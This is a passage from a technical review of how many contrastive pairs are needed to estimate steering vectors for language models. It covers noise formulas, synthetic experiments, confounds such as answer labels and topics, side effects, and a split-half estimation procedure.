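With R = 25, n = 107 and d = 4,096, the error in each direction is about 0.8% of the gap D. If the same total error were spread over 768 dimensions, it would be 1.7% in each direction. A developer who wants to protect one particular unrelated concept would therefore need fewer pairs in a wider model.

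The table gives the three predictions, starting from R = 25 at a width of 4,096 and keeping the gap D constant. The last column shows the number of pairs needed to keep the error on one unrelated concept at about 0.8% of D.

| Width d | Cosine of 0.9, fixed noise per coordinate | Cosine of 0.9, fixed active features | Fixed error on one unrelated concept, fixed active features |
|---|---|---|---|
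| 768 | 20 | 107 | 570 |
| 4,096 | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| 8,192 | 213 | 107 | 53 |

Only the last column supports the conjecture that crowding raises the number of examples needed. There, a narrow model needs more pairs because the same error is concentrated in fewer dimensions. If the noise per coordinate is fixed, a model with a larger embedding dimension needs more examples, which runs against the conjecture because the wider model has more room for its concepts. If the number of active features is fixed, neither claim holds for the direction as a whole. However, wider models might have more features active at once, in which case T would grow with d even under the additive model.

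The support in the last column is limited in two ways. First, it applies only to concepts that are absent from the pairs. A feature that appears in every pair with a random sign and strength D leaves an error of D/√n along its own direction, which is 10% of D after 107 pairs at any width. Second, concepts overlap, so even a perfect vector moves an unrelated concept by about 1.6% of the gap at a width of 4,096. Estimation error adds √(R/n) times as much, so once n exceeds R, overlap is the larger cause and more pairs do little to reduce the total.

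Noise may also spread over far fewer dimensions than the model's full width. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) measured the effective dimension of concepts in networks that classify images, meaning the number of directions along which examples of one concept vary substantially. It averaged about 35 in the last layer of one network, which had 2,048 units. If noise in a language model were confined to 35 dimensions, an unrelated concept within them would receive an error of 8% of D in the example above, about eleven times the error when noise spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions.

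Sorscher and colleagues derived a signal-to-noise formula for learning a concept from m examples. Their classifier averages the examples of each concept and assigns a new image to the nearer average, which is equivalent to using a difference in means as a probe. Most of the noise terms shrink in proportion to 1/m, as they do here. The signal-to-noise ratio also improves when the noise is spread over more dimensions, because errors in the average then rarely line up with the variation in a new image. With five images per concept, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time on concepts the network had not seen in training.

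A classifier can be this accurate even when the estimated direction is imprecise. Suppose that the squared distance between two concepts is half the total variance of either one, and that both vary along the same 35 dimensions, none of them aligned with the line between the concepts. The classifier's error rate depends partly on how much the two concepts' directions of variation overlap, and *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* includes a separate term for this overlap in its version of the formula. With that term included, five examples of each concept give an error rate of about 1%. For estimating the direction, R is 4, so the difference in means has a cosine of only 0.75 with the true direction. If it were used as a steering vector, its unwanted component would be almost 90% as long as its component along the target.

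## Testing the calculation where the true direction is known

Bhattarai and Alhanai compared steering vectors with the known true directions in 6,000 synthetic runs, and also ran tests on six real models. The synthetic activations are sums of feature directions, as in the derivation above, so these runs check the sample-size formula under conditions that suit it.

### The synthetic experiment

Each run uses a set of m directions of length 1 in d dimensions. One of them, v₀, is the target concept. An activation is

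x = α v₀ + Σ βᵢ vᵢ

where α is the strength of the target and only a random k of the background coefficients βᵢ are nonzero. The nonzero coefficients follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3. The target's mean strength is 3 + Δ/2 in positive activations and 3 − Δ/2 in negative ones, so the class gap Δ is the same quantity as D in the formula. The target is about as strong as any active background feature, and only this shift between the classes sets it apart.

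| Quantity varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Width d | 512, 768, 2,048, 4,096, 5,120 |
| Features per dimension m/d | 1, 10, 100 |
| Limit on the overlap of any two directions | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24 |
| Active background features k | 20, 40, 80, 120 |
| Class gap Δ | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 |

These values give 1,500 combinations, and Bhattarai and Alhanai ran each one with four random seeds. Every run took the difference in means over 400 contrastive pairs and recorded its cosine similarity with v₀, called recovery. They then compared recovery with the signal-to-noise ratio introduced earlier and with three other measures that a developer could also compute in a real model:

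- Mean alignment is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's own difference.
- Manifold capacity depends on how few random dimensions are enough to keep the positive and negative activations linearly separable.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the pair differences vary along, using the distances between neighbouring points.

The table gives the rank correlations, which are 1 when two quantities put the runs in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

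| Measure | Recovery | Active features | Overlap limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.91 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Mean alignment | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.42 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai treat the three columns as rival explanations of what the signal-to-noise ratio detects and conclude that it detects recovery. However, the number of active features partly determines how good recovery is, so the first two explanations are compatible.

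### Predicted recovery with 400 pairs

The formula requires the total variance T of the pair differences. The setup is most naturally read as having every activation draw its own set of active features. If so, a background feature active in only one text of a pair adds its squared strength to T, on average 3² plus the variance of the strength. The paper gives the distribution of strengths as N(3, 2) without stating whether 2 is the variance or the standard deviation. This average is 11 if 2 is the variance and 13 if it is the standard deviation.

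The two texts in a pair have 2k active background features in total, with little overlap when the set is large. The noise ratio R is therefore about 22k/Δ² or 26k/Δ². The table gives the formula's predicted recovery for n = 400, with the standard-deviation reading in brackets.

| Class gap Δ | 20 active features | 120 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.08 (0.07) |
| 0.8 | 0.61 (0.57) | 0.30 (0.28) |
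| 1.8 | 0.86 (0.84) | 0.57 (0.54) |

Even at the largest gap, 400 pairs are not enough to reach a cosine of 0.9 when 20 features are active. With 120 active features, it would take 2,400 pairs to recover the direction equally well.

Whether the spread of 2 is a variance or a standard deviation makes little difference, because most of the noise comes from features that are present in one text and absent from the other. It would matter more if both texts in a pair had the same active features, because the features' average strengths would cancel and leave only the random variation around the average. At a gap of 1.8, the predicted recovery would then rise to 0.97 for 20 active features and 0.85 for 120 if 2 is the variance, or to 0.94 and 0.76 if it is the standard deviation.

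### Why signal-to-noise ratio tracks recovery

Most of the 0.91 correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. The positive and negative activations vary independently in this experiment, so the denominator of the signal-to-noise ratio, the summed variance of the two classes, is T. The numerator is the squared length of the estimated vector, which averages D² + T/n. Dividing gives

SNR ≈ 1/R + 1/n

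and substituting this into the formula for the cosine gives

recovery² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

Since n is always 400, a higher signal-to-noise ratio means better recovery regardless of width, overlap or number of stored features. The formula therefore predicts a rank correlation of 1, apart from sampling error. Mean alignment also depends only on R and n in this setting, so its correlations are nearly identical.

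Sampling error probably explains much of the shortfall from 1. With 120 active features and a gap of 0.2, 1/R is about 0.000015, while 1/n is 0.0025. At a width of 512, chance alone would typically change the 1/n term by about 0.00015, ten times 1/R. The order of the hardest runs is therefore largely random.

Bhattarai and Alhanai checked whether pooling different settings had inflated the correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and recovery. Within a single configuration, where only the gap and the random seed vary, the median correlation was 0.92. Pooling therefore does not explain the correlation, but a high value is expected from the arithmetic, since a larger gap raises both quantities.

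The correlation of −0.33 between recovery and the number of active features, k, depends heavily on the values chosen for the experiment, so it doesn't show that k has little effect. R is proportional to k/Δ², and k varies only sixfold while Δ² varies 81-fold. Ranking the 20 combinations of k and Δ by the formula gives a correlation of −0.40 between signal-to-noise ratio and k, close to the measured value, and 0.90 between signal-to-noise ratio and the gap, Δ. If the gap were fixed, the formula would rank the runs exactly by their number of active features.

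Intrinsic dimension behaves differently because it depends on the structure of the noise rather than on the gap. Its correlation with recovery was −0.42 across all runs, but the median correlation within a configuration was only 0.006. More active features make the differences vary in more directions and also make recovery worse, which would explain the correlation across all runs. Once k is fixed, the remaining cause of good recovery is the gap, which intrinsic dimension does not measure.

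### What the experiment leaves untested

Every run used 400 pairs, so the experiment does not test the formula's main prediction, that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. With 120 active features and a gap of 1.8, the formula predicts a recovery of 0.33 with 100 pairs, 0.57 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. Repeating the runs with different numbers of pairs would test this.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also varied the two quantities most relevant to the conjecture about crowding, width (tenfold) and features per dimension (a hundredfold), but they do not report a separate effect of either on recovery. The formula predicts almost no effect when the number of active features is fixed. The pooled and within-configuration correlations are similar (0.91 and 0.92), which suggests that signal-to-noise ratio relates to recovery in much the same way at every width. This does not show whether recovery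 itself changes with width.

The formula does predict slightly lower recovery when more features are stored, as the conjecture suggests. With 512 features and 120 active in each text, the two texts in a pair would share about 28 active features by chance, and the average strengths of those features would cancel. With 51,200 features in the same 512 dimensions, the texts would usually share none. At a gap of 1.8, the predicted recovery is 0.61 with 512 features and 0.57 with 51,200. Recovery drops because texts share fewer features when there are more to choose from, and the drop would be the same if all the directions were perpendicular.

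An earlier toy study, *Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024), did report an effect of density. It varied the complexity of a classification task, roughly the number of features per dimension, and found that steering vectors worked less well as complexity increased. More flexible methods, some of which use projections, lost performance only when data were scarce. However, the paper lists the absence of superposition as a limitation of its setup, so the decline must have had another cause.

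The near-zero correlation with the overlap limit is weaker evidence than it appears. Some limits were impossible to meet, since by the frame-theory bound given earlier, 5,120 directions in 512 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.042, which is above the strictest limit of 0.04. Other limits may have had no effect. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair among 409,600 random directions would overlap by about 0.11, so raising the limit from 0.12 to 0.24 would change nothing unless the directions were deliberately placed closer together.

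The background coefficients are also independent, so the experiment leaves out overlapping features that tend to occur together, which is the case where overlap should matter. Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap in work on recovering features from synthetic data, where one generator draws its directions independently and so leaves out correlation and hierarchy.

Closeness between directions may affect steering even if it does not affect estimation. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues studied directions from sparse autoencoders, which require no contrastive pairs. The density of neighbouring directions and the cosine similarity with the nearest ones partly predicted how strongly a feature had to be steered to produce a fixed effect, with rank correlations up to 0.55 in magnitude. Collecting more pairs would not change that relationship.

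### Steerability in real models

For the tests on real models, Bhattarai and Alhanai used instruction-tuned models from three families and 38 multiple-choice datasets. Twenty-six of the datasets concern personas (such as agreeableness or willingness to defer to authorities), five concern truthfulness, and seven concern safety. They used half of each dataset to compute a steering vector and its separation measures at each layer, and took the test questions from the other half. They then compared each vector's separation measures with its steerability, which is the slope of the model's preference against steering strength.

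The table gives ordinary (Pearson) correlations with steerability, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Mean alignment | Manifold capacity | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
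| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor. It is the best for five of the six models in this table, but mean alignment has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. In practice, the two are about equally informative.

These correlations could arise because some layers have both better separation and greater steerability, whatever the concept. To check, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what remained. Across all models, the correlation for signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74. Subtracting each dataset's average instead, which leaves only differences between layers and models, also gave 0.74, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56. They did not apply the two controls together. There is also less independent evidence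 than the number of observations suggests, because a model with 32 layers contributes over 1,200 points from only 38 datasets.

Two other studies linked similar measures to how well steering works. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and 36 datasets as Braun's study of sample size. Steering worked better on datasets where the pair differences pointed in similar directions and where the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering vector. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues) measured how far apart the positive and negative activations were along the steering vector in Gemma 2 9B, and found that this separation identified the best layer for steering on five multiple-choice datasets.

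Intrinsic dimension predicted steerability poorly throughout. Controlling for layer reduced the correlation to 0.07. The correlation also varied by type of concept, and was negative for personas but positive for truthfulness and safety. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that intrinsic dimension mostly follows changes in geometry from layer to layer. These results fit the sample-size formula, in which the cosine depends on the total amount of noise, not on how many directions the noise occupies. They are only indirect evidence about crowding, since intrinsic dimension does not measure how many features a model has.

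### What else could explain the correlation

In the synthetic runs, recovery varied because 400 pairs were often too few. A shortage of pairs is unlikely to be the main reason steerability varies between real datasets. The persona questions come from a collection with about 1,000 examples per dataset, so each vector used roughly 500 pairs. At R = 24, the upper end of the range estimated for most of Braun's datasets, 500 pairs would give a cosine of 0.98 with the true average difference. Braun and Eickhoff's group also found that vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99 with one another, although samples that large from one dataset probably share many examples.

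The length of the vector could also explain the result. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not rescale their vectors to a common length, so adding one unit of a longer vector moves the activation further and can produce a steeper slope. Squared length is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. On the persona datasets, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. The full ratio correlated more strongly in five of the six models, with 0.70 and 0.65 for the Llama models. Length therefore explains part of the result in some models, but the noise term adds information.

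Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that an unknown third variable could drive both separation and steerability. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a candidate, the model's preference among the answers before steering. In Qwen2.5 7B, questions on which the model strongly preferred one answer gave longer activation differences that pointed in more consistent directions. Vectors built from these questions steered more strongly, but giving all vectors the same length removed much of this advantage.

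The model's initial preference also influenced which answer a vector steered it towards. Yu and colleagues built vectors for Gemma 3 4B from the difference between correct and wrong answers, using questions from a social bias test and from SafetyBench, the source of Bhattarai and Alhanai's seven safety datasets. The same vector steered the model towards whichever answer it already preferred, whether that answer was correct or wrong. A dataset whose desired answers the model already prefers could therefore have both a high signal-to-noise ratio and high steerability. Controlling for initial preference when correlating the two would test this, but Bhattarai and Alhanai did not do so.

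Average steerability can also hide failures on individual questions. Across the 36 datasets that Braun and colleagues studied, steering moved about a third of test examples away from the desired answer, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only contrastive activation addition on multiple-choice questions and did not measure the fluency of the steered text. Bas and Novak scored open-ended responses for 50 behaviours and found no relationship between separation and steering quality, but they did not divide the separation by the noise.

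## Errors that more pairs cannot remove

Many steering vectors built from several hundred pairs still shift the model's answers to some test questions the wrong way, even though that many pairs should make sampling noise small. Adding more pairs reduces only this noise. It does not help if the positive and negative texts consistently differ in something besides the concept, if the concept's true direction overlaps with those of other concepts, or if the concept has no single direction.

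### How a confound limits the cosine

A confound is another feature that is stronger on average in one class than in the other. The sample-size formula ruled this out by assuming that every unwanted coefficient averages to zero. Without that assumption, the difference in means is

v = D u + m w + ē

where w is a vector of length 1 in the confound's direction, m is the average difference in the confound's strength between positive and negative texts, and ē is the sampling noise. If w is perpendicular to the concept's direction u, the squared cosine between v and u is approximately

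cos² ≈ 1 / (1 + r² + R/n)

where r = m/D is the size of the confound relative to the target. As n grows, R/n goes to zero but r² stays the same, so the cosine cannot exceed 1/√(1 + r²). A confound half as strong as the target therefore caps it at 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The table gives the cosine for R = 25.

| Confound relative to target (r) | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
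| 0 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The confound and the sampling noise contribute equally when n = R/r², or 100 pairs when r = 0.5. Beyond that point, extra pairs mostly give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Two halves of a large dataset would produce nearly identical vectors, because both halves contain the same confound.

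A confound does not have to appear in every pair to cause error. A feature as strong as the target gap gives r = 0.5 if it appears in 75% of the positive texts and 25% of the negative ones. Small confounds also add up. Ten perpendicular confounds with r = 0.2 each have a combined r² of 0.4, which limits the cosine to 0.85.

If the confound is related to the target, the cosine can make the vector look better than it is. For example, if the two directions have a cosine of 0.5 and r is again 0.5, the limit is 0.94 instead of 0.89. But the vector raises the related concept's reading by 0.8 for every unit of the target, compared with 0.5 for an exact vector.

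### Topics, lengths and answer labels

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measured the effect of a planted confound. The experimenters took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. Each steering vector was the target concept's average activation minus the average over all concepts.

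With the skewed dataset, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction. If the topic and concept directions are perpendicular, the vector's cosine with the concept can be at most 0.53. The steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Deleting the topic component brought the score back to 0.58, so that component accounts for essentially all of the loss.

Other confounds are traits that tend to occur with the concept. Refusals, for example, are usually shorter and more apologetic than helpful answers, so a vector computed from ordinary refusals and answers would contain brevity and apology as well as refusal.

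The model's answer can also be a confound. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied Llama 3.2 1B on logic questions whose correct answer was either "entailment" or "contradiction". The model always answered "entailment", so it was right on one kind of question and wrong on the other. The vector they built from the difference between successful and failed cases was therefore mostly the difference between the two answer labels.

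Applying the vector to questions whose correct answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy from zero to 100%. Applying it to questions that the model already handled well lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. Accuracy on these questions fell similarly, to 44.2%, when the vector was extracted with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, so the problem was in the data rather than in the use of averages.

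Answer position has its own direction in a model's activations. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examines models as they write multiple-choice questions and groups the activations by where the model will later place the correct answer. Subtracting one group's average from another's gives a vector that steers the answer's position. If the correct answers in a dataset fall on some letters more often than others, a vector built from that dataset could therefore partly steer towards a position.

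Balancing the letters is necessary, but it leaves a bias that Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets. In a typical question, the model reads a statement about working in secret and answers "(A) No" or "(B) Yes" to whether it would make that statement. The researchers split the desired answers equally between A and B and, where relevant, between Yes and No.

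Steerability still depended on whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No", and whether it was labelled A or B. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No", while the easier letter varied by dataset. Balancing the letters does not make the model respond equally to the vector for both letters. The concept may also shift the activation differently depending on the letter. If the shift is c₁ when the desired answer is A and c₂ when it is B, the average is halfway between them and matches neither exactly.

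Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A model's width or its number of stored features cannot explain why one dataset works better than another in the same model.

### Building pairs that cancel

The most direct way to avoid a confound is to make the two texts in each pair identical except for the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this with a template and 100 subjects per concept. One pair is "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and others replace the chef with a teacher or a coach. The subject and the grammar cancel within each pair, and varying the subject averages out anything specific to happiness in chefs.

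Even these 100 pairs all use the same two words, "happy" and "sad", so anything peculiar to those words remains in the average. Using "cheerful" and "gloomy" in some of the pairs would reduce their effect. For the concept of depth, the template contrasts "a flower is far away" with "a flower is nearby", so the first text is always one word longer, even with a thousand different subjects.

Filtering pairs by length reduces the length confound but does not fully remove it. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) contrasts lists of clue words and discards a pair if its two lists differ by more than two tokens. If the positive list were always one token longer, every pair would pass and the confound would remain, so the average length difference across the dataset should also be close to zero. *AutoLexSteer* also merges pairs whose positive lists are nearly the same, since near-duplicates make the sample look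 larger than it is.

For behaviours that take a whole answer to express, a developer can instead pair answers to the same question. *ORBIT* (2026) uses 1,184 questions in 18 categories that can be answered in any tone. The model being steered answers each question twice, once under a system prompt asking for the tone and once under an opposing prompt. *ORBIT* uses up to 150 pairs per tone, spread across the categories, so the answers in each pair share a topic and the full set covers many topics. The answers in a pair can still differ in length. If empathetic answers run longer, the developer could ask for a fixed length in both prompts or select pairs of similar length.

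A developer can balance a feature exactly if it takes only a few values. For Yes/No questions, this means using all four combinations of answer letter and answer word equally often. The developer can assign features that are hard to match or count, such as the names or settings in a story, at random and independently of the class.

Randomising which text a feature favours adds little to the number of pairs needed. If a feature with r = 0.5 favours the positive text in a random half of the pairs and the negative text in the other half, it adds 0.25 to the noise ratio. This raises R from 25 to 25.25, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about one more pair. If the same feature always favours the positive text, the cosine stays below 0.9 however many pairs are used.

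The choice of prompt format may be a confound, since Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt types and found that they often differed in direction. Mixing formats is a sensible precaution if the vector has to work in more than one.

Yuan and Vlachos propose a check for label confounds that a developer can run after building the vector:

1. Find related tasks that use the same answer labels and on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
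2. Apply the vector to every question in those tasks.
3. Count how many correct answers change to the label that the vector favours.

Testing on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, would miss the problem because the labels never come up there.

### Side effects of an exact direction

Suppose a developer has found a concept's direction exactly and adds 8 units along it. If a neighbouring concept's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with it, the neighbour's reading changes by 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. At a width of 4,096, an unrelated concept typically has a cosine of about 0.016, so its reading would change by about 0.13.

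Later layers determine whether such a change affects the output. A later layer that filtered out readings below 0.3 would remove the neighbour's reading at a steering strength of 2 but not at 8. Overlap between two directions is therefore not enough to show that steering one concept will affect the other. If a probe is perpendicular to the target's direction, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", steering the target does not change the probe's reading at all.

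Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether moving a word along one scale of meaning also changes where the model places it on another. They worked with token embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, in three Gemma 3 models from Google. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, they averaged the differences between ten pairs of antonyms to get a direction. After moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, they asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or with "cruel".

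Across pairs of scales, the side effect grew in proportion to the cosine similarity. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. Many pairs had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, far above what random directions would give.

These overlaps largely followed human judgement. The cosine between two scales correlated at 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on those scales were related in a survey. When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the embeddings to remove shared variation, words' positions matched human ratings about 20% less well. Some of the overlap may therefore be part of what the concepts mean, and removing it could make the vector represent the target less accurately.

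The experiment is less direct evidence about steering vectors in middle layers, where each activation also depends on the surrounding text. Ten antonym pairs is a small sample, and the pairs may share a confound. The kind word in a kind–cruel pair is nearly always more positive than the cruel one, and the same is true of the beautiful word in a beautiful–ugly pair. Overlap due to a general good–bad feature could be part of both concepts or a result of how the pairs were chosen.

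Side effects are common in complete models too. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tried to suppress refusals or to reduce hallucinations or bias, and measured the effects on other behaviours across 18 datasets. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements changed the most, typically by more than 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other two. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, to the left in one model and to the right in another.

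Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause of these side effects, but they state that their empirical claims do not depend on this hypothesis. Their caution is justified because confounded training data or a real causal link between behaviours could produce the same side effects. For example, a model that no longer refuses requests might also judge moral dilemmas differently.

One of their results suggests that overlap does not explain all the side effects. Contrastive activation addition and a method based on principal components reduced unsupported factual claims in Llama by a similar amount, but the first made the model more likely to contradict the text it was given, and the second made it less likely. If all side effects came from one true direction overlapping with others, two methods that had found that direction should have the same side effects. The methods also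 differ in which tokens they modify, so this is not a clean comparison.

A developer could look for the cause of side effects by rebuilding the vector from pairs with different topics and formats. Any side effects that disappear probably came from a confound, while any that persist could come from overlap. Sparse autoencoders are one way to correct for overlap. Siu and colleagues also reduced side effects by steering less often. When suppressing refusals, they applied the vector only to prompts that resembled the target cases, which did not make the steering less effective.

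### Many directions with the same effect

The calculations so far assume that each concept has one true direction. A 2024 experiment with Qwen 1.5 1.8B Chat cast doubt on that assumption. It started from a vector that made the model answer in Python code, then trained new vectors to have the same effect on a later layer. Each new vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of them made the model write code, even though the activation space has only 2,048 dimensions.

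A simple objection is that all these vectors might contain a small amount of one true code direction. Perpendicular vectors can do this, but only within a limit. If c₁, c₂ and so on are their cosines with a single direction, then

c₁² + c₂² + … ≤ 1

At most 11 mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same vector. If 800 mutually perpendicular vectors all have equal cosines with it, each cosine can be at most about 0.035.

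Such a small cosine could still be enough, because the later vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 contains 0.7 units of the code direction, the same amount the original would contain with a cosine of 0.1. The new vectors also stopped producing code when scaled down to a length of 7, as one would expect if they contained little of the true direction.

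Other evidence fits this explanation less well. The average of 20 such vectors should also produce code, because it would still contain 0.7 units of the code direction and much less of everything else. But the model refused to answer, and it produced code again only when the average was scaled back up. The explanation also implies that about 6% of random vectors of length 20 would contain at least 0.7 units of the code direction, so steering with such vectors would be an easy way to test it. Alternatively, many different directions may produce code, such as separate directions for different programming keywords.

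In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a more controlled setting. They trained vectors to reproduce a model's gains from reinforcement learning, again requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. On a science benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first vector and 62.0% with the eighth. In larger models, the later vectors generally scored closer to the first. Eight perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine of 0.35 with one shared direction, so this result does not rule out a single direction either.

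Both experiments trained vectors for their effect instead of averaging over pairs. A difference in means, by contrast, converges to a single vector as the number of pairs grows, because a given population of pairs has only one true average. But if many directions have the same effect, successful steering with that vector does not show that it is the direction in which the model represents the concept.

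Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument formally in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small steering strength λ, adding λv to the activation changes the logits by approximately λJv, where J is the matrix of how sensitive each logit is to each number in the activation. If a vector z has no effect on the logits, so that Jz = 0, then v and v + z steer identically. A vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, so there may be no z with exactly zero effect, but a z with very little effect would cause the same problem in practice.

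Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They built vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, from 50 pairs each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector barely changed how strongly automatic classifiers detected the trait. Vectors from principal component analysis also scored about the same as the difference-in-means vectors, although the cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. At −0.54, the vectors point in partly opposite directions, so similar scores may mean that neither had much effect on the trait.

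In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits about as far as steering itself had. This was 67% to 73% as far as they moved when the steering vector was replaced with a random one. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress this difference, but a ratio of about 71% would be expected even if the perpendicular vector were no different from a random one, because two unrelated vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. The ratios in Llama were lower, between 47% and 68%, which is better evidence that some directions affect the logits less.

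If part of a vector's error lies along directions that hardly affect the output, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 may steer as well as one with 0.95, so fewer pairs may be enough than the sample-size formula gives for 0.95. Using fewer pairs is safe only if the error is harmless for every behaviour the developer cares about, which can't be established with a classifier for one trait.

### Concepts with several dimensions

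If a concept covers several features, the average may match none of them. Suppose half the pairs in a corrigibility dataset involve accepting new goals and half involve accepting shutdown, and the model represents these in perpendicular directions, with equal gaps between the positive and negative means. The difference in means then converges to a vector halfway between the two directions, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may resist steering because the model represents each as several separate behaviours. In that case, it would help to split the dataset but not to enlarge it.

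The model represents some concepts as a single quantity that varies along a curve. The days of the week are an extreme example, because they lie roughly on a circle. To build a vector for "one day later", a developer might pair each day with the next and average the seven differences. These differences go around the circle and return to the start, so they add up to zero. The gap D is then zero, and adding more pairs cannot produce a useful vector, even though the model represents every day clearly.

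In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B represents the release dates of songs, films and books. Dates from 1950 to 2020 followed a curve through several dimensions. A difference in means between old and new works would give one straight line across this curve, and that line might be off the curve for dates in the middle. Modell instead fitted a three-dimensional curve and used a different steering vector for each target year. At the layers where this worked, the model became more likely to give a release date within two years of the target, and it usually still completed the prompt with a valid year.

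Fitting such a curve takes far more data than averaging pairs. Modell used half of a dataset of 29,503 works for fitting and warns that the method needs many more examples than the activation has dimensions. For the largest current models, this could mean tens of thousands of examples, unless the developer first reduces the number of dimensions.

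## Measuring when enough pairs have been collected

A developer can estimate the noise ratio R from a small pilot set, because vectors built from two separate samples differ more when each contains more noise. The developer can then use this estimate to calculate how many pairs to collect. The estimate measures only how precisely the pairs determine their average, so the developer still has to test whether that average steers the model as intended.

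### The split-half procedure

1. Write a pilot set of about 40 contrastive pairs and record their activation differences at the chosen layer.
2. Divide the pairs at random into two halves of h pairs each, with no pair in both, and average each half.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity s between the two averages. Repeat with many random divisions and take the mean.
4. Estimate R = h(1/s − 1).
5. Choose a target cosine c, calculate n = R c² / (1 − c²), and collect that many pairs.
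6. Repeat the split on the full set to check the estimate.
7. Test the vector on prompts that played no part in building it.

The formula for R follows from the additive model. Each half-average is D u plus its own noise. The two noise terms are independent, so they contribute nothing on average to the dot product, which is D². Each half-average has a squared length of about D² + T/h. Dividing gives

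s ≈ D² / (D² + T/h) = h / (h + R)

and solving for R gives the estimate in step 4.

Suppose a developer splits 40 pilot pairs into two halves of 20, and the directions computed from the halves have a cosine of 0.5. Then R = 20 × (2 − 1) = 20, and reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the direction that unlimited pairs would give takes 20 × 0.9025/0.0975, or about 185 pairs. Once the developer has collected those pairs and split them into halves of about 92, the cosine between the halves should be about 0.82. If it is only 0.7, R is closer to 39 and the developer needs about 365 pairs to reach the target.

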